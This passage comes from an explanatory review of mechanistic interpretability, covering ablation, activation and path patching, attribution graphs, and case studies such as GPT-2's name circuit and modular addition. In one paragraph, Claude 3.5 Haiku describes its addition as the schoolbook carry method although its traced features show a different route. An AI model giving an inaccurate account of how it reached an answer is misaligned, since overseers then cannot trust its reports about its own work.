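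A description of what activates a part leaves out what the part does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found no simple pattern in the inputs that activated one feature in Google's Gemma 2, but when they activated it themselves, the model wrote words related to reputation. They score descriptions of such effects by intervening on the feature, letting the model write, and measuring how much the resulting text helps another model guess the description.

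### Replacing an activation

Ablation, the simplest intervention, replaces a part's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input.

The choice of replacement value can change the result. Setting an activation to zero can break a later part that merely needs its usual input, as in the earlier example of a constant output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. But the part may never output its mean value. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, and later layers may respond to 5 differently than to either 0 or 10.

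Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling for this reason, though a resampled activation may still be inconsistent with the others in the run. However, their search algorithm did badly with resampled values on two of Tracr's compiled transformers, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead.

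### Copying activations between two prompts

Activation patching is more specific than ablation because the researcher chooses what differs between two runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as a clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as a corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. A third run repeats the corrupted prompt with one part's activation replaced by the saved one. Let D be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Then

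share restored = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

A share of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

Suppose three components, A, B and C, each have an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that

D = −4 + 2A + 2B + 4R(B + C − 1)

where R replaces negative numbers with zero. The last term contributes only when B and C are both active. D is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. The table also gives the results of the reverse experiment, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run.

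| Patched | D, clean into corrupted | Share restored | D, corrupted into clean | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 25% | 2 | 25% |
| B | −2 | 25% | −2 | 75% |
| C | −4 | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| B and C | 2 | 75% | −2 | 75% |

C seems irrelevant in the first experiment because restoring it has no effect while B is still corrupted. In the reverse experiment, corrupting C removes half of the difference. The effects of the individual components add up to 50% in the first experiment and 150% in the reverse, so they do not measure what fraction of the answer each component is responsible for.

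Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one shows which parts are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which parts are necessary for it. If either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, testing them one at a time with the first method identifies both. The second method misses both, because the part left intact still produces the behaviour. Attention heads that back each other up behave somewhat like this.

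Restoring a late part can also hide the earlier parts it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring only the head does not bring back "Prize", but restoring only the neuron does, because its saved activation already includes the effect of the head's copying.

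Patching finds only the parts that process what differs between the prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, the experiment can find parts that track the leader, but not parts that establish that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words, instead of swapping the words themselves. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the importance of neuron layers around layer 16, but swapping words did not. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it never normally reaches. In a smaller GPT-2 model, noise made one helpful attention head look harmful, apparently because it disrupted that head's normal attention.

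Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference, D, because probabilities can hide parts that work against the right answer. With only two possible answers, a fall in D from 0 to −1 lowers the probability of "Paris" from 50% to 27%, but a fall from −4 to −5 lowers it only from 1.8% to 0.7%. Restoring a harmful part in a corrupted run may therefore seem to have almost no effect.

### Testing a single connection

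Zhang and Nanda also tested patching on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had found three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name into the answer. Patching one head at a time detected at most one of the three, whether they measured probability or logit difference. They concluded that finding the full circuit takes manual inspection and path patching, which changes what one part sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere.

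*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that found the three heads, gives the procedure. To test whether head A affects head B directly, the researcher:

1. runs the model on the original prompt and on a different one, saving the activations;
2. runs the original prompt with A's output taken from the other prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs, and records what B would now compute;
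3. runs the original prompt again, changing only B, which gets the recorded value.

Any change in the answer must have come through the connection from A to B. In that study, the neuron layers can still change in step 2, so the connection includes routes through them but not routes through other heads.

Path patching can separate mechanisms that look the same when researchers patch whole parts. Suppose two parts, A and B, both affect the answer, and B takes input from A. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that A might act only through B, or might act on the answer directly while B strengthens or weakens its signal. Changing only what A sends straight to the output changes the answer in the second case but not in the first. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general, formal way to state claims about where in a network a behaviour is located.

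### Estimating the effects of many patches

Patching every part separately is impractical in a large model. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which would need its own run.

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. Let a be a part's activation in the run that the researcher wants to alter, and let δ be the change that patching would make to it. For a small change, the output measure D is nearly a straight line, so

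D(a + δ) − D(a) ≈ g · δ

where g is the gradient of D with respect to the activation, and the dot means multiplying slot by slot and adding. A run on each prompt provides δ for every part, and one backward pass provides every g.

The approximation cannot show how parts combine. In the example with A, B and C, it correctly gives an effect of 2 for patching B's clean activation into the corrupted run and 0 for patching C's. Its estimate for patching both is the sum, 2, but the real effect is 6.

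Attribution patching also fails when the gradient is close to zero at the starting point but not further along. Suppose an attention head draws on two positions, and the first scores 6 higher than the second. The head then takes 99.8% of its information from the first position. If patching reverses the scores, this share falls to 0.2%, but the gradient at the starting point is so small that attribution patching predicts a fall of only 3 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for later steps. The fix adds less computation than two ordinary runs.

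Another error arises when a part helps the answer directly but harms it through later parts. If these effects are +10 and −9, the total is 1, but overestimating the harm by 10% reduces it to 0.1 and makes the part look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues make such errors less likely by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also recommend using attribution patching to find candidates, then testing the top ones with real patches.

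In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to the network's response after the patched part. They add the next term of the approximation, which for a single number is half the curvature times the square of the change. If D = a² and patching raises a from 1 to 1.5, the gradient predicts an increase of 1 and the extra term adds 0.25, giving the exact increase of 1.25. In a real network, the correction requires one more backward pass for each part. The size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate serves as a warning score. A ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the doubtful estimates.

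Large changes must be split into several smaller steps because the curvature varies along the way. With five steps, the method reduced the error on Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82%. Correcting for only the patched neuron's curvature was worse than making no correction.

### Pruning the network automatically

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the network as a graph in which the nodes are parts, such as attention heads and neuron layers, and an edge means that one part's output feeds into another. The researcher supplies prompts that show a behaviour, corrupted versions of them and a threshold. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

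1. It starts at the output and takes one incoming edge.
2. It replaces what passes along this edge with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. It measures how far the predictions are from the full network's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than the threshold, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
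5. It repeats this for the other edges into the same node, then moves back through the network to earlier nodes.

The edges left at the end are the proposed circuit. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number greater than 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges included all five component types in their circuit.

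Success depended on the settings, including the measure of performance and the choice of corrupted prompts. In one case, the order in which ACDC tested the edges also mattered. This is expected if two parts back each other up, because the algorithm can remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. ACDC also needs a separate test for each edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported better results from the gradient-based estimate. After using either method, researchers still have to work out what the remaining parts do.

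### Tracing a whole computation

ACDC searches for a circuit, usually made of whole heads and layers, that the model uses on many similar prompts. An attribution graph instead shows how features led to one output for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder and substituted it for the neuron layers, creating a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that were very easy to predict.

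The replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular output, so researchers adjust it to fit the chosen prompt. At each layer and position, they add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These additions appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (the share each head takes from each position) and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

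Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The effect equals the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, which is the sum over all the routes between them that don't pass through another feature. Suppose a feature at an earlier word has an activation of 5, and an attention head takes 80% of its information from that word. If the head took all its information from that word, each unit of activation would add 0.5 to the second feature's input. The edge between the two features is then 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2. If another feature contributes −0.6 and an error node contributes 0.3, the second feature's total input is 1.7. The same method gives the effects of features on the output logits.

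The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To choose which nodes to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and convert each node's inputs into shares that add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along every route to the output. If one node supplies half of a second node's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, the first has a 20% influence by that route. Dropping the least influential nodes usually shrinks the graph about tenfold and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand. For example, the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" activates three features for "digital" in different contexts, but all that matters for the acronym is that the word begins with D.

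In the graph for this prompt, features for each word lead to features for its initial, which lead to the answer, "DAG". The graph describes the adjusted replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model by reversing the sign of the activations of a group of features. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also affected the features for saying "DA".

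More systematic tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The replacement and original models responded fairly similarly one layer after an intervention, but diverged more in later layers. Predictions about adjacent steps are therefore more trustworthy than predictions about long chains. The tests on particular prompts were fairly lenient, because the researchers changed whole groups of features and usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

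Training a cross-layer transcoder takes considerable computing power, but other researchers can now skip this step for several open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes public software that draws graphs for these models using existing transcoders. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through neurons instead, but they also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling divisors when they calculate effects. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends Anthropic's software to models that read images, and reports that a graph for a simple question about a picture takes 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

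### What attribution graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs were of little use on some prompts. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question about a familiar name, a researcher has to know to look for those inactive features, perhaps by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

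The largest omission comes from freezing attention. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows information passing from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the heads attended to that word.

Four months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled in much of this gap. In a standard attention layer, the score that a head gives an earlier position is qᵀWk, where q is the list of numbers at the current position, k is the list at the earlier one, and W is a fixed table of weights for that head. If q contains a feature with direction u and activation 3, and k contains a feature with direction v and activation 2, this pair contributes 3 × 2 × uᵀWv to the score. The whole score is the sum of these contributions, plus terms for biases and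 reconstruction errors. Researchers can therefore list the pairs of features that made a head attend to a position.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one set of heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what these heads could match at "Sally", the model predicted common aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". They also traced a multiple-choice answer to heads that attend to features for correct answers. They could change the model's answer by weakening those features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one.

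Two transcoder features several layers apart can be connected by a huge number of chains of attention heads, which makes it hard to tell which heads carried an effect. To find out, Kamath and colleagues built a different kind of graph, using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then passes through only one layer of heads. However, effects that pass through the neuron layers are no longer linear, and the resulting explanations may hold only for inputs very close to the original.

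Their method also explains each position's score separately, but a head's attention to a position depends on that score relative to the others. A word may get most of the attention because its own score is high or because something lowered the other scores. The separate explanations contain this information, but researchers still have to inspect them to find the important inhibitory effects.

Some newer attribution graphs still hold attention fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, shows where information flows through attention but leaves why it flows there to future work. Other researchers are studying attention heads directly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which a head compares positions into a few readable components. Luger, Kamath and colleagues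 (2026) built *HeadVis*, a tool for examining what a head does across a large body of text, much as researchers already do for neurons and features.

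## What does a finished reverse engineering look like?

A few explanations cover every step from a network's input to its output. The most complete one describes a transformer that only does addition. Others each cover just one of a language model's many behaviours.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, a total that reaches a fixed number p starts again from zero, as hours do on a clock. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to do this with p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly too.

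The network turned out to place the numbers around a circle and add them as angles. With p = 7, one step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at A = 257.1° and 4 is at B = 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines these according to two trigonometric identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

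Here cos A = −0.22, sin A = −0.97, cos B = −0.90 and sin B = −0.43, so the results are −0.22 and 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is two steps around the circle. A and B add up to more than 360°, but a full turn doesn't change a cosine or sine, so the network needs no separate step to start again from zero.

The network still has to give every possible answer c a score. If C is the angle for c, the score is

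cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the right answer. Cos C and sin C are fixed for each c, so the output weights can store them, and this last step needs only multiplication by those weights and addition.

One circle gives a poor margin, because the answers next to the right one score nearly as well. In the example they score 0.62, and with p = 113 they would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies. At frequency k, each step around the circle is k times as long, so the number n is at 360° × kn/p. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while an answer that comes close at one frequency tends to do badly at another. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, two frequencies give:

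| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The network with p = 113 used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

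Nanda and colleagues found much of the evidence for this in the weights. The table that turns each number into its starting list of activations contained waves at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network significantly used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the logits depended almost entirely on ten directions among the neurons' activations, two for each frequency. The functions cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in activity along these directions. A sum of five cosines of the predicted form accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

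They then tested the explanation by removing parts of the logits and of the neurons' activations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the parts that the explanation leaves out were slightly harming the answers. Removing only the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

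The account is least exact about the multiplication. Neurons cannot multiply two activations, so they can only approximate the products in the identities. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing such products at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Formulas of this kind fit the other 79 neurons less well.

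Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results for other values of p and for networks with more layers. The number of frequencies varies from about three to eight, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Different training settings can also produce a different algorithm.

Researchers who looked for waves in networks trained on modular multiplication found them at every frequency, which suggested a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a poor choice of variables. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except zero has an exponent. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore equivalent to adding their exponents modulo 6. In a one-layer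 transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, relabelling the numbers by their exponents reduced the waves to a few frequencies and sorted the neurons neatly by frequency, which supports Olah's point about variables.

### Choosing between two names

OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on ordinary text, so any part of it may have many functions. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* explains how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a drink to". Its method is similar to listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

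The researchers started from the logits and worked backwards with path patching. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes (the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John):

| Class | Position where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Find that record and signal a repeat |
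| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | The final "to" | Pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers (3) | The final "to" | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers (2) | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (8) | The final "to" | Do most of their copying when the name movers are missing |

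Induction heads, which matter well beyond this task, work like the string-copying program that Huang and colleagues recovered. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "cat" and raises the logit for "sat". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at "sat" that the word before was "cat". The procedure does not depend on the particular words, so it also works for sequences that never occurred in training.

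*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this for one artificial task. In its experiment, models predicted synthetic sequences with the output of every induction head set to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the damage probably did not come just from setting heads to an unusual value.

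Researchers also have a partial theory of how training produces induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training can change the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer in only 19 independent ways. In their experiments, three of these were enough to account for the appearance of an induction head. The time before one appeared grew with the square of the input length.

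In the sentence about Mary and John, the induction heads at the second "John" attend to the word after the first one, as usual, but the S-inhibition heads use their output as a sign of where the first "John" was. The researchers showed this by changing the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads. This caused at least 88% of the fall in logit difference that they got by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that fall, so the signal is mostly about position. A researcher who had labelled the induction heads only from their behaviour on repeated sequences would not have expected them to have this role.

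The name movers were easier to confirm. They gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. The researchers also calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name, and the name was among the top five candidates over 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20%.

To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about three different people. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. The researchers left the neuron layers in place, so the circuit did not have to reproduce everything the model does.

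The circuit did less well on a harder test, which looked for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Random sets produced only small gaps, but a targeted search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit must be missing something that the model can use. Such parts are easy to miss: the researchers discovered the backup name movers only after removing all three name movers at once, which lowered the logit difference by just 5%.

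The explanation did help predict a failure. Since the model finds the right name partly by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name, "John", more likely in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

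Much remains unexplained, including why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and what the neuron layers contribute. Removing any one neuron layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit also explains only the choice between two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the same task using sparse features, reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small. That is much lower than 99.3%, probably because a model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank another word first.

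### Three behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study a far larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. They chose to publish cases where they had learned something from the graphs.

One of these is the sum 36 + 59. The graph contains two main routes to the answer. The first route goes from features for the numbers' approximate sizes to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to a feature for totals near 92. The second goes from features for the last digits, 6 and 9, to a feature for that pair of digits, and then to a feature for totals ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but if the first narrows the total to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

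The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs this intermediate step. A unit in a transcoder, like a neuron, adds up contributions from its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a unit were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because they make 5. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so the unit's totals for these two pairs have the same combined value as before. At least one must therefore exceed the threshold, and the unit would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. So no single unit can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, but a later unit can do so by combining several units that each detect a particular pair.

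The researchers tested the two routes by reversing groups of features in the model. Reversing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments confirm that the routes are largely separate, but don't show exactly how the model combines them.

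The same features also operate outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do it. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it reached 95.

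The second behaviour is the recall of a state capital in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph contains this route, which runs through "Texas" features, alongside a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later traced the same behaviour through neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

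The third is rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The same intervention at other positions had no effect on the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

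This is good evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write a line that leads to it. It is less clear how regularly the model does this, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

The transcoder had 30 million features and still left an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. Holding attention fixed also hid an essential step when Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features in all three languages, but the features for opposites seemed to work by changing where attention heads attended, so the graph could not show how they turned "small" into "large".

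### Networks trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to reverse engineer by keeping most of their weights at zero. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few slots of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many slots.

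To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. The parts were very small, such as a single neuron or one slot that an attention head reads.

One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

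1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the current position uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value raises the logit for a double mark, and a negative value raises the logit for a single one.

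Suppose the text so far is `'hello`. The two neurons' signals are then 1 and −1 at the quotation mark and 0 elsewhere. The head attends mainly to the mark and copies a value close to −1, so the model closes the text with a single quotation mark. These parts are enough to do the task almost perfectly, and removing them from the full model severely damages its performance. They have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also contribute to other behaviours. Only some of the parts kept the same meaning on general Python code.

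A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. With one open bracket in ten tokens the average is 0.1, and with two it is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But if the list with two open brackets runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, which is below the threshold.

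Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a simple list with two brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar average. The successful prediction is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because the researchers worked out the failure from the mechanism before testing for it.

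The third circuit they studied tracks whether a variable called current holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value. When the name appears again, another head finds that place and copies the type from it. Together the two heads work much like a previous-token head and an induction head. The researchers were less sure of this account because some parts had no single clear meaning.

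Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

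Even in these models, each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to explain, and the team picked them because they looked simple. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

One possible way round this problem is to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple functions that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are early results on a four-layer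 model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have understandable roles, far more than in ordinary models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a new way to split up a language model's weights after training. This kind of method could avoid the extra compute of sparse training if the resulting pieces prove as easy to understand as the weights of sparse models.

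### How complete the explanations are

The four explanations differ both in how many inputs they cover and in what they leave out:

| Case | Inputs covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | All 12,769 pairs | How some neurons contribute to the multiplication |
| Choosing a name | Sentences of one kind | The neuron layers, and backup routes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt per graph | Attention patterns, and whatever the transcoder missed |
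| Closing quotation marks | One task in Python code | What the same parts do in other code |

We can't rank these analyses by their published percentages because the percentages measure different things. The 95% for modular addition is a share of the variation in all the logits, while the 87% for GPT-2 small is a share of the average difference between two logits. The case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku have no comparable figure.

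A better comparison uses three questions that He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) take from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes, what algorithm it uses, and which physical parts carry it out. For a cash register, the answers might be addition, adding column by column with carrying, and particular gears or chips. Researchers have answered all three for modular addition and for closing quotation marks. For GPT-2 small, they have the algorithm and most of the attention heads, but not the neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they have outlines of algorithms for particular prompts, but the parts in those outlines belong mostly to the transcoder, so the graphs don't show which of the model's own neurons add 36 and 59.

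## How can a correct explanation be told from a plausible one?

GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between two names kept 87% of the model's performance on one test but did badly on another. Researchers can test an explanation in several ways, and each can miss certain kinds of error.

### Three criteria for circuits

*Interpretability in the Wild* proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(X) is the average task score, such as the logit difference, when only the parts in X work normally. C∖K is the circuit without the parts in the set K.

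- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone scores about the same as the model.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit, so the two still match after losing the same parts.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is a set K of other parts for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large, so each part matters in at least one situation.

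Suppose a model has three parts. Part A writes the right answer and produces a score of 4. Part B is a backup that does nothing while A works but produces a score of 3 if A is missing. Part E has no effect.

| Circuit | Its score | Its score without A | Model's score without A | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 | Completeness |
| A and B | 4 | 3 | 3 | None |
| A, B and E | 4 | 3 | 3 | Minimality |

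The first circuit is perfectly faithful, but a researcher relying on it would expect removing A to destroy the behaviour. B passes the minimality test because removing it once A is gone lowers the score from 3 to 0.

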